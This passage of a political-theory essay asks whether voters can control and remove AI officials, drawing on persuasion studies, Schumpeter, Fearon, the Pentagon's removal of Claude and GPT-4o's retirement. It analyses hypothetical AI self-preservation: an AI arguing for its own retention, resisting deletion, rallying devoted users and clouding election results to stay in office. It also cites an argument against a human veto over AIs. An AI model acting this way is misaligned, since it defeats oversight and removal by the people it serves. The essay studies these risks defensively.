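Rival messages would still limit the government's influence, but less effectively. The opposition can't issue birth certificates, so its assistant would reach fewer people. Both sides might also depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone has access to the best systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. The model an opposition party rents might refuse to criticize the government more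 often than it refuses to defend it.

Distrust is probably the most reliable limit on how far a government's AI assistant could sway voters. People who dislike the government know whose assistant they are using, and the results of DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that many of them would argue with it. But their distrust would not protect the government's supporters, or people with no party who think the assistant is neutral. An AI adviser that nobody knows about would also arouse no suspicion.

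### When an AI argues for itself

In all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the position and told the AI to argue for it. No experiment had an AI argue that it should hold power, or that people should keep using it. Such an argument could have a larger or smaller effect than those in the table. Listeners might discount it because the AI has an obvious interest in it, or they might defer to the AI as the expert on its own work. The contest with human experts gives some reason to expect a larger effect, because the AI's lead over humans was greater among people who knew less about the issue, and few voters know much about how an AI official does its job.

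The closest evidence comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models that were not instructed to persuade. Half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots, such as how human-like they should be and what sources they should use. About 44% of the people who discussed these topics said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings of the chatbot proposals changed by an average of 1.3 points out of 10 in either direction, compared with 0.9 for proposals on American politics.

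The changes were fairly reassuring. On average, people's views tended to move in the same direction as in deliberative polls, where citizens had discussed the same proposals with each other and questioned experts. A control group that talked to the models about travel showed no such pattern. But the views of people in the deliberative polls also grew closer together, and those of people who talked to the models did not. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar results don't prove that the models changed people's minds in a similar way. The models also had nothing to gain from the answers, whereas an AI official might lose its post.

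People's views can also shift against AI in government. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning about ChatGPT's bias made participants less willing to let politicians use AI to gather information on policy. An official's opponents could therefore campaign against the AI itself and expect some success.

A city could run a simple, direct test of how far an AI can persuade people to keep it in use. It could randomly assign residents to one of two versions of an assistant that provide the same service, only one of which explains its own merits when people use it. Researchers could then ask both groups whether the city should renew the contract. The test would not show how many people would want to keep a familiar system without any argument, as some GPT-4o users did when OpenAI withdrew it.

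## When opinion shaped by the official still counts as the people's judgement

If the city's test showed that the assistant's account of its own merits made residents much keener to renew its contract, the city would have to decide whether their votes still counted as a judgement on the assistant. The votes would be genuine and the count honest, but the assistant would have helped to shape the opinions behind them.

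1. Voters control an official only if they can decide against it for reasons that it does not supply.
2. Voters decide by judging the official's conduct.
3. If an AI official shapes that judgement thoroughly enough, voters have no reasons except the ones it supplies.
4. Voters therefore do not control such an official, however free the election.

In the first premise, a reason that the official "does not supply" should mean one that it cannot withhold or alter as it likes. A minister who announces that hospital waiting times have doubled supplies the reason for her own removal, and the election still works as it should. The election stops working as a control when the official can choose whether to supply the reason. Similarly, an auditor who sees only the figures that a company hands over can report only the losses that the company admits, so the auditor doesn't control the company. The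 third premise is a matter of degree, and the persuasion experiments found nothing close to complete control of anyone's judgement.

### Schumpeter and Lindblom

The economist Joseph Schumpeter doubted that voters had a judgement of their own. *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (Schumpeter, 1942) attacks the theory that the people decide public questions by electing representatives to carry out their will. The theory requires citizens to know what they want, interpret the facts correctly and draw their own conclusions, independently of pressure groups and propaganda. Schumpeter thought people came fairly close to this at home, at work and in some local matters, where they feel the consequences. But he thought the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into national questions than into a game of bridge, where every mistake brings an immediate penalty. He concluded that groups with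 something to gain can create the public's will as well as influence it. He called the result a "manufactured will", and said that it was "the product and not the motive power" of politics.

Schumpeter compared the shaping of public opinion with advertising and thought the problem was worse in politics. A pretty girl on a poster can't sell a bad cigarette for ever, because smokers try the cigarette. Voters can seldom try out a policy without risking much, and its effects are harder to interpret. He accepted that the public may be wise in the long run, but thought people could meanwhile be fooled, step by step, into things they did not want. He also conceded in a footnote that even genuine wishes are the product of past influences, including propaganda, so it is hard to distinguish a genuine will from a manufactured one.

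In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom pointed out that citizens' wishes are supposed to guide their leaders, and that if the leaders form those wishes, the control is circular. He meant business leaders as much as politicians. In a 2000 interview, which appears in Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he said that elites find violence burdensome and so teach people to value hierarchy, trust and obedience instead. Elites don't need to conspire to do this, and they come to believe the lesson themselves. Citizens hear a great deal from businesses and politicians, but the messages overlap so much that they offer few real alternatives.

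Evidence that would settle whether circularity exists is hard to find. *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983) quotes Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl as observing that the prevailing consensus in every existing democracy favours the groups that are already better off. Circularity would produce such a consensus, but people might also have reached it by comparing the alternatives for themselves and deciding to keep what they had. Similarly, an 80% approval rating for an AI official could result from the official's influence on public opinion or be a fair response to good service.

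Lindblom's book also described a type of government that relies on persuasion and education rather than coercion or markets, with Cuba and Mao's China as examples. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this naïve, because control over the means of persuasion is itself a form of power. The reviewer's point would still apply to an AI official that ruled mainly by explaining things, even though it would presumably be much gentler than Mao.

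In the interview, Lindblom hoped that a small group of attentive citizens might be enough to improve a democracy, and he compared them to careful shoppers. Most customers never look at the price of lettuce, but perhaps 5% do, and shops keep prices down for fear of losing them. The comparison depends on the shop charging everyone the same price, which lets the careful shoppers protect the rest. An AI official that talks to citizens privately could give its most attentive critics excellent answers and everyone else worse ones, much as Williams and colleagues' therapy model singled out the users it could exploit.

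### Why influence alone cannot void a verdict

The obvious reply is that all leaders shape opinion. Péter Magyar changed many Hungarians' minds before they voted Orbán out. If influence made a vote worthless, that vote would be worthless, and so would a vote to remove an AI official if the opposition had persuaded people to cast it. Madison also allowed governments to influence opinion before it settled.

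In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge described representatives who act on what they expect voters to want at the next election. Such representatives have a reason to change what voters will want, and several years to do it. Mansbridge did not condemn this, but asked whether they were educating voters or manipulating them. Another political scientist, Lisa Disch, went further in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), arguing that people often have no settled interests before someone represents them. Tenants, for example, may not think of themselves as a group with common interests until a politician starts to speak for them. If representation partly creates the interests it serves, nobody can test a government by comparing its policies with what people wanted before anyone had spoken to them. Disch proposed looking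 instead at how far the process lets people object and takes up their objections.

This reply defeats any version of the argument that objects to influence itself. It is weaker against the version above, in which an official supplies all the reasons voters have. Mansbridge's representatives face challengers who can tell voters something different, and a government would fail Disch's standard if its citizens had stopped objecting because they heard only from it. It is hard to say which kinds of influence leave voters able to decide against the official.

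### Testing an official that raises the price of water

Suppose an AI official runs the water supply of a dry city. The reservoir is falling, so the official raises the price for the households that use the most water. The policy is sound but unpopular, and the official defends it in the months before residents vote on whether to keep the official.

The official's claims should at least be true. If the reservoir has fallen by a third and the official says it has fallen by half, residents are voting on false information. But true claims can also mislead. The official might say that the average bill will rise by 4% and leave out that large families' bills will rise by 30%. Schumpeter described selective information, even when correct, as an attempt to “lie by speaking the truth”. The official's most important claim may also be a forecast, such as that the city will run out of water within six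 years at the old price, and nobody can yet know whether that is true.

Residents should also know when a message comes from the official, so that they can allow for its interest. If it sends the same text in the names of invented neighbours, it deceives them even if every sentence about the reservoir is correct. Openness is harder to define when a resident asks the city's assistant why her bill has gone up, because the explanation she needs may also be the official's defence of its policy.

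Live opposition requires more than a legal right to object. Someone who thinks the city should first repair its leaking pipes needs the leakage figures and a way to reach the same residents. Schumpeter kept this part of democracy even after he gave up on the will of the people, and he redefined democracy as a competition between leaders for votes. The competitors must also disagree about something, as Lindblom's complaint about overlapping messages implies. If three parties each have an assistant and all three assistants defend the price rise, residents hear the same argument from each. Opposition also carries a risk here, because the policy is sound and its opponents might win.

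A chance to reconsider lets residents judge the policy by experience instead of by arguments. By a second vote, two summers later, they would have paid the bills and seen what happened to the reservoir, much as Schumpeter's smokers judge a cigarette by trying it. The effects of persuasion also fade with time, while the bills keep arriving. But this works only when results appear soon enough. If the official had instead pleased people by keeping water too cheap, they might have been content for fifteen years, until the wells failed. The official could also persuade residents again before each vote.

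The final test is whether the official would have lost office if it had behaved badly. Suppose the city had plenty of water, and the price rise paid a favoured contractor for a pumping station nobody needed. If residents would have approved that too, their approval of the sound policy is no evidence that they control the official. This test matters most because it applies the first premise of the circularity argument to a particular official. Truth, openness, opposition and reconsideration are valuable largely because they make a bad official more likely to lose. Voters have controlled an official that lies clumsily and loses office for it, even though it failed the test of truth. Another official might tell the truth, be open about its role and face opponents, yet survive the pumping station deal because none of them found the contractor's file.

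A city can't observe what voters would have done in a different case, but it could estimate this with an experiment. The AI would argue as persuasively as it could for the sound policy to one random sample of volunteers and for a needless price rise to another, and the city would then tell all of them what it had done. An election victory would be very weak evidence that the city needed the higher price if 62% of the volunteers approved of the sound policy and 60% of the needless one, but much stronger evidence if the figures were 62% and 25%. The estimate would be too favourable if the AI argued less persuasively in the experiment than it would with its post at stake.

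### An AI that uses only true and relevant arguments

The hardest case for these tests is an AI official that never says anything false or irrelevant. It would give up some of its influence, because the most persuasive settings in the experiments also made models less accurate. Its supporters can say that it improves the electorate's judgement. If Schumpeter was right about how little thought most people give to politics, an assistant that correctly answers each resident's questions about the reservoir is a great improvement. The official's interest in the result is also no reason to disregard what it says, just as a court doesn't ignore a sound alibi because the defendant wants to go free.

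One objection is that nobody has time to hear every relevant truth, so the official must select, and a selection can mislead. Supporters could tighten the rule by requiring the official to give the most important facts on both sides. But the official would then be summing up the evidence, as a judge does for a jury, in a case about itself. Reasonable people also disagree about which facts matter most.

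Critics can add that voters cannot tell this AI from a deceptive one. A resident who hears thirty claims about water in one conversation cannot check them all, and listeners' suspicions were a poor guide in the contest with human experts. If people learn to trust an honest official, a dishonest successor that sounds like it could exploit that trust.

The last objection is that approval from people the official has persuaded adds no evidence that it behaved well. A numerical example can test this. Suppose that 70 out of 100 officials are good, and that voters left to themselves approve 70% of the good officials and 30% of the bad ones. When the officials are skilled persuaders who say only true things, voters approve 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, since even a bad official can say some true things in its own favor.

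| | Without the persuader | With the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Good officials approved | 49 | 63 |
| Bad officials approved | 9 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 75 |
| Share of approved officials who are good | 84% | 78% |

The supporters are right that voters reach more correct verdicts, but approval has also become weaker evidence that an official is good, as the critics say. It would become worthless as evidence only if good and bad officials won approval equally often. Rejection has become stronger evidence that an official is bad, because 12 of the 19 rejected officials are now bad, compared with 21 of 42 before. But the persuader also doubles a bad official's chance of survival. Good conduct now improves an official's chances by 30 percentage points, down from 40, so the threat of rejection gives officials less incentive to behave well.

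The gain in correct verdicts also depends on most officials being good. If only 50 of the 100 are good, persuasion lowers correct verdicts from 70 to 65, and it raises them only when more than 60 are good. Honest persuasion therefore helps voters most when they least need to control their officials. A city with strong independent evidence that its official behaves well could welcome such persuasion, but a city relying on the election to find out would have more reason to worry.

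### If the AI judges better than the voters

Someone who trusts the honest persuader might ask why it should have to persuade anyone. Schumpeter described a human precedent in Napoleon, who as First Consul reached a religious settlement in 1801 and 1802. It was hugely popular in France, but Schumpeter thought no democratic process could have produced it. Each side could accept terms from Napoleon that it could never have offered to the other. A government can apparently give people what they want without taking instructions from them.

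*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is a personal guest post that the blogger Matthew Adelstein wrote while visiting the research organisation Forethought. It argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. The AIs would first have to show that they had no hidden motives, were good at moral philosophy and had managed less important things well, such as a company. If the handover came early, there should ideally be a legal way to reverse it. But the essay opposes a permanent human veto, which it compares to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

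The essay offers two replies to the objection that this would disenfranchise people. The first is that voting may be valuable mainly for the decisions it leads to. The second is that most future minds may be digital, and a politics run by humans might exclude them. Both replies are controversial, and the second depends on guesses about how many digital minds there will be and whether they will be conscious.

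The case is weakest where the chess comparison fails. Beginners know that Carlsen is better than they are because the rules of chess settle who has won, but no such rules settle moral questions. The essay says people should ask the AI whether its conclusions are objectively right, once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy. That assurance has to come from another source, or the argument is circular in the way Lindblom described. The summary of Forethought's podcast interview with Adelstein also lists the difficulty people have in evaluating philosophy beyond their own level. A sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

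Some readers of the essay were more worried about who would own the AIs. One objected that a company or state could make its AIs virtuous until people handed over power, and then rewrite them. A reply in the discussion was that AIs under such an owner's sway presumably wouldn't be virtuous, but this does not answer the objection, because the owner would rewrite them after the tests. The essay suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree before they take a decision. That would provide some opposition if the AIs did not all have the same blind spots.

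Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason why independent assurance could be hard to get. Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still question its governors and eventually replace them, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. If an AI were far more capable than everyone overseeing it, these checks would weaken together, because each needs somebody who can evaluate the AI independently. People could not simply judge the AI by its results either, since it could foresee and shape the measures they used.

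Part of this conclusion comes from Rost's definitions. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the checks, so it is unsurprising that the checks then fail. Rost answers a related objection, that democratic standards were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler, by showing that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks. That shows the standards can be met, but not how capable a real AI would have to be before it failed to meet them. The water official might be well short of that point. Residents who could never follow its pricing model can still check the reservoir's level on a gauge that the official doesn't control. Rost also considers only a single AI, and accepts that several checking one another might do better.

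In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) warns that people would not notice they had lost control. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed a culture, people would think they had changed their own minds and see nothing to resist. Sahoo concludes that elections are an insufficient safeguard because they rely on voters to recognise the problem. Sahoo's proposals include citizens' assemblies with binding powers over new uses of AI before they are deployed, and an index of how much influence humans retain over their culture.

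This argument is difficult to test, because Sahoo offers no clear way to tell whether a contented public has been captured. The assemblies would draw their members from the same public, so they could help only if they met before opinion had changed much. The index has a similar problem, since one part of it measures the share of social time people spend with each other rather than with AI. If neighbours in the dry city spent an evening repeating the water official's arguments to one another, their score would go up. Sahoo also acknowledges that communities might legitimately choose a culture shaped by AI, and says that the framework must respect that choice while preserving the means to change course later.

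Philosophers have asked whether rule by AI would be wrong even if it worked. Many object that nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that this opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. But even if an algorithm has no duties to the public, the people who install it do. Albania's Constitutional Court took roughly this approach to Diella.

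Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, also argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. This is plausible for at least one common complaint, that epistocracy raises some citizens above others, because an AI need not be a citizen. Donahue's own objection is that every form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement.

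This objection applies even to an AI that always decides correctly. However, the victims of a bad decision may reasonably care more about the decision than about their people's moral record, which will contain failures as well as achievements. A people might also take pride in having chosen a good AI and kept it honest. Still, Donahue's idea gives voters a reason to care how an official won them over. If the residents of the dry city weighed the case for saving water, heard the objections and agreed to pay more, they could fairly take some credit for the full reservoir, even though an AI had made the case. They would deserve much less credit if they would have agreed to any price the official proposed.

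## Carrying out a vote to remove and replace an AI official

Suppose the residents of the dry city weigh the arguments for themselves and vote the water official out. Somebody then has to carry out their decision. When a human official loses, one person leaves office and another takes over. An AI can leave office in several senses, and in some of them the same judgement would still determine the price of water.

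### What removal could mean

The city could end the AI's authority, cut its access, switch to another version or change developer.

| Kind of removal | What ends | What may stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ending its authority | Its title or legal power to decide | The same system, advising whoever decides now |
| Cutting its access | Its connection to files, accounts and equipment | The same system in other departments, ready to reconnect |
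| Switching version | One particular model | The developer, its methods and much of its training data |
| Changing developer | The old owner's control | Habits that rival models share, and procedures built around the old system |

Of the ways to remove an AI official, ending its authority may change the least. If Albania repealed the decrees on Diella, officials could keep following the platform's advice on tenders. Cutting off an AI's access does more, because a system that can't read the files or control the valves can't run a water supply. But the next mayor could restore that access in an afternoon.

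Voters who replace an AI official with another version of the model may still get an official that tends to act in the same ways. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, put three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each, and had another AI score the replies out of 10. Average empathy scores hardly differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, the score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Users had complained that the newer models lacked empathy, so voters might also misjudge what a new version had changed, though the users may have been right about something the AI scorer missed.

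A government that objects to how a developer trains its models has a reason to switch developers. Emil Michael, a US defence undersecretary, gave this reason for dropping Anthropic in 2026, complaining of policy preferences “baked into the model” (The Hans India, *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). But models from rival developers can share habits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and developers now usually suppress the persona. However, an AI official's speeches and published decisions could also enter rival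 models' training data and influence their behaviour.

An AI's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. By September, ChatGPT could pass a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen a different one. A government could therefore replace an AI official between elections without telling anyone, or announce a new one and keep using the old model. Voters can't check that their vote has been carried out unless they know which model is making the decisions.

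### What a replacement needs

To replace an AI official, a government needs a successor ready to serve, people or systems to do the work in the meantime, and records the successor can read. The US Defense Department had to find all of these in 2026 when it removed Claude. A cabinet secretary, not voters, ordered the removal, and Claude held no office, but the department used AI for work as serious as choosing targets and planning operations.

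Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a 6 March order gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, with exemptions only for critical work where “no viable alternative exists”. At the time, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the military was using it in the war with Iran.

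OpenAI had just signed a deal with the department, but its system was not ready to replace Claude. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Meanwhile, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Replacing Claude was also difficult because Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some users delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was over. One official said staff were complying because “no one wants to end their career over this”.

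The removal went faster than the contractor had feared. As of 11 September, the department expected to have all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the order (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later, Anthropic lost its legal fight against the designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). So a rich, determined customer with other suppliers competing for its business can replace even a deeply embedded AI. The dry city might have none of those advantages. Its new official would also need to know which pipes the old one had patched and which households it had allowed to pay late, and perhaps only the old official had kept track.

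### Keeping an official that voters think is bad

These difficulties can keep an AI in office even when most voters think a rival would do better. Let G be what the rival would add each year, T the number of years voters look ahead, and C the cost of changing over. Voters gain by replacing the incumbent only if

G × T > C.

Suppose the rival would save the city 10 million euros a year over a four-year term, or 40 million in all. If the changeover costs 30 million, replacing the incumbent is worthwhile. But suppose the city has closed its own engineering office and let the AI redesign every maintenance procedure, so that the changeover costs 60 million. Voting the incumbent out would then leave residents 20 million worse off. To make replacement worthwhile, the rival would have to save more than 15 million a year, which is the changeover cost divided by the length of the term (C/T).

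This can happen without the AI persuading anyone or planning it. Each procedure it takes over may be an improvement, and each one adds to C. Voters who looked ten years ahead would still replace it, since they would give up 60 million to gain 100 million. But the disruption comes first and the savings later, so a mayor facing re-election in two years has good reason to leave the system alone. If reliance keeps growing, replacing an AI official is cheapest early in its service, when voters know least about how well it does the job.

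### The two removals of GPT-4o

Part of the difficulty of replacing an AI is emotional, as OpenAI found when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o. The company released the model in May 2024, and it remained the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting online under #keep4o. OpenAI soon gave in and restored the model for paying subscribers. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) puts the reversal at less than 24 hours after the removal, though other accounts say it took days.

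Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts, written in the nine days around the change. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Users' rights came up in 52% of the posts that said the change had been “forced” or “imposed” on the writer, compared with about 15% of the others, but there were only 31 posts in the first group. Few people discussed moving to another company's chatbot. Lai suggests that users couldn't imagine taking their companion with them because they thought it existed only in GPT-4o. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote that without GPT-4o “he's not Rui”.

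Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found attachment to GPT-4o in 78% of 74 Japanese posts from the first two days, but in only 38% of 76 English ones. Naito argues that such attachment makes a model harder to withdraw or change later, even for safety reasons. By Keeman and Keeman's measure, GPT-4o did have a safety problem. In their scenario about a child who self-harms, it scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. People can be devoted to an AI official for its warmth without noticing such a fault.

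On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust the models' warmth. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. That very small share probably understates the model's appeal, because people who didn't pay could no longer choose it.

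A petition to keep the model had 21,900 signatures that February. Wu's study, published in August 2026, covers a longer period than Lai's. It uses 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Daily posting peaked around the final retirement, not the first removal. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2% of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini classified the posts and Wu has checked only part of its work.

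This time OpenAI did not give in, but the retirement was not quite complete. Business customers could still use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could use it for longer through OpenAI's programming interface. But Wu notes that the later version used in ChatGPT disappeared from that interface on 17 February, leaving developers with older versions under the same name.

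A small group of attached users delayed the removal of an AI by about six months and influenced the character of its successors. OpenAI then removed it despite what seems to have been a louder protest. By then most users had moved to other models, and OpenAI believed it had a replacement with the qualities people had missed. It had also given two weeks' notice. One case isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most, but all of them would make it easier to switch.

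The comparison with an election is limited. A company made both decisions, and it could have ignored the protesters the first time or obeyed them the second. GPT-4o also exercised no public power. A fringe of 0.1% would rarely decide an election, but the people who rely on an AI official for permits and pensions could be a majority. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o sought the protest. It wrote its own eulogy only because OpenAI asked it to during the launch of GPT-5. An AI official that tried to stay in office could find its most devoted users and encourage them to organise, which might produce a much larger movement.

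### Why defeated rulers leave

OpenAI's staff could switch GPT-4o off despite its admirers' objections. A defeated government is harder to remove, because it commands the police and the army until it leaves office. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), offered an explanation of why such governments usually leave anyway. Suppose a coin toss decided who governed. The losers could fight the result, but fighting would harm them, so they do better to wait if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss. Unlike a coin toss, votes also show how many people are on each side, and so roughly who would win a fight, which Przeworski called “flexing muscles”.

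Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, puts a version of this argument into figures. Let p be a party's chance of winning each election, q its chance of seizing power for good by force, and α the share of the country's wealth that the fighting would destroy. The party accepts elections if

p ≥ (1 − α)q.

If fighting destroys a fifth of the wealth and a party would win the fight half the time, it accepts elections as long as it expects to win at least 40% of them. If automated weapons and surveillance raise its chance of winning a fight to 90%, it accepts elections only if it expects to win at least 72% of them. Przeworski conceded that votes stop predicting who would win a fight once warfare becomes professional and technical. Software that did the work of soldiers would make votes an even worse predictor.

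If removal means deletion, an AI that cares about staying in office has no later election to wait for. Then p is zero, and under the condition the AI would resist whenever it had any chance of success. The hope of returning to office would make it easier to remove, but Ferejohn showed that such hope also weakens the threat of removal as a reason to behave well. Fearon (2011) reaches a similar trade-off for political parties in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, the published version of the earlier paper. An AI trained to accept removal would avoid this problem, although the people who control it might still face it.

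Fearon objected that, on Przeworski's account, a literal coin toss would share out power just as well as an election. In Fearon's model, a ruler falls only if enough citizens protest at once. Each citizen knows how the ruler has treated them but not what others have experienced, and nobody wants to protest alone. An election gives them all the same information on the same day. If the ruler loses and stays, or cancels the vote, everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) similarly treats the rule for deciding who has won as a focal point, something people can coordinate around without arranging it beforehand.

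A defeated AI official could make this signal less clear without altering any ballots. It could tell some citizens that the count was in dispute, and others that most of their neighbours had accepted its staying in office. Przeworski counted such tactics as a form of non-compliance. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* quotes him on losers who try to “drastically reduce the confidence of other actors in democratic institutions”. Fearon warned in a 2011 paper that subtle fraud can have the same effect, because people may disagree about whether anything has happened that warrants a protest.

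### A state that needs fewer people

Protest works partly because rulers need other people to carry out their orders. Police officers can refuse to clear a square, and clerks can ignore a dismissed minister's signature. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has done much to keep states responsive to their citizens, perhaps more than elections have, and that AI could remove it. Governments want a productive population because they depend on its taxes, but they could come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead. They also have to avoid antagonising the people who staff their security forces, which would matter less if machines did most of the policing. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply laws, and they would have fewer chances to do so if AI drafted and interpreted those laws. Citizens might keep voting while their votes had less and less effect. This could happen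 without any AI seeking power, since each ministry would have ordinary reasons to automate, such as cost and speed.

The main precedent for this argument is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so has less need to care what its citizens think. The precedent is suggestive, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. Countries that have working elections before they automate might fare better than the argument implies.

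The argument is clearly premature as a description of 2026. Human judges ruled on Diella and on Anthropic's designation. Human staff took Claude off the Pentagon's systems, and human police officers could still enter a data centre and have the power cut. An AI official that refused to leave would have no guards of its own. These facts mean that voters in most places could still have their verdict enforced. They don't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who are describing where gradual automation could lead.

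The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic still gives the argument some support. Soldiers who refuse an order protect the public partly because a government can't replace a whole army quickly. Anthropic also refused certain uses of its system, and the Pentagon arranged to replace that system in about seven months. Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that an elected government answers to voters for how it uses force, while a company does not. But this reply relies on the vote alone to restrain the government, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting has never been the only restraint.

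The people who would carry out a removal don't always help the voters either. The staff who stalled over Claude used their discretion to keep an AI in place against orders from above. And a police force that relies on the official's system for its radios, rotas and pay may be unable to act against the official, however willing its officers are. Removal depends on having enough people who can carry it out without the AI's help. In the dry city, one engineer with a key to the pumping station and a paper map of the valves might be enough to enforce the vote. If the last such engineer retired in the official's third year, the residents could vote the official out and still need its cooperation to get water.

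## Rules and institutions that keep the judgement independent

An engineer with a key to the pumping station protects only the last step of the loop. Voters' information and judgement, which come earlier, also need protection. Several countries limit how governments may use public money and authority to win elections. These laws were written for human officials, but they address a similar problem.

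### The German neutrality rule

During the 1976 election campaign, West Germany's press office and several ministries distributed millions of leaflets and brochures about the government's record and bought advertisements listing its achievements. The opposition Christian Democrats (CDU) sued, and in March 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this publicity had violated the constitution. According to Kliegel's *Freedom of Speech for Public Officials*, the Court reasoned that an election confers legitimacy only if voters can form their opinions freely, and that the popular will must rise from the people to the state, not the reverse.

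The rule protects voters' judgement, the third step of the loop, but still lets governments communicate with the public. They may explain their policies, justify unpopular measures and describe laws in plain language, according to *Inhalt und Grenzen der Öffentlichkeitsarbeit von Bundestagsfraktionen* (2006), a paper by the German parliament's research service. They may not spend public money to support or oppose a candidate, because that money comes from citizens of every opinion. The Law Library of Congress adds that governments must take particular care once the president has announced the election date, usually about six months before the vote.

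The Court applied the rule to Chancellor Angela Merkel in 2022. Two years earlier, a state premier in Thuringia had won office, apparently with votes from the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Merkel called this "unforgivable" at a press conference in South Africa, and government websites published the transcript. The Court held by five votes to three that both the remarks and their publication violated the AfD's right to compete on equal terms, according to its summary, *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election of the Minister-President* (2022).

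In the full judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court said that neutrality applies outside election campaigns too, and that a statement is judged by how an objective listener would understand it, not by what the speaker intended. This test suits an AI, whose intentions may be impossible to establish. An assistant that disparaged the opposition would break the rule whether a minister had instructed it to or it had learned to because users rewarded it.

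German ministers can still campaign as party politicians if they don't use the resources or authority of their office. An AI official has no such private role. Everything it says uses public resources, so the rule would cover all of it. The dissenting judge, Astrid Wallrabenstein, thought ministers should be free to side openly with their parties, but she regarded giving the public factual information as administrative work that must be accurate, objective and restrained. Most of what a government assistant does is work of that kind, so even she might agree to apply the rule to it.

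However, the rule only protects competition between parties. An AI that urged people to keep using AI in government might not break it, because that would not obviously favour any party unless the parties disagreed about the issue. The remedy also comes late. The 1977 ruling came after the governing coalition had already won the election, and Merkel had left office by the time of the 2022 ruling. But the parties harmed by a breach can bring the case themselves, so enforcement doesn't depend on the government's goodwill.

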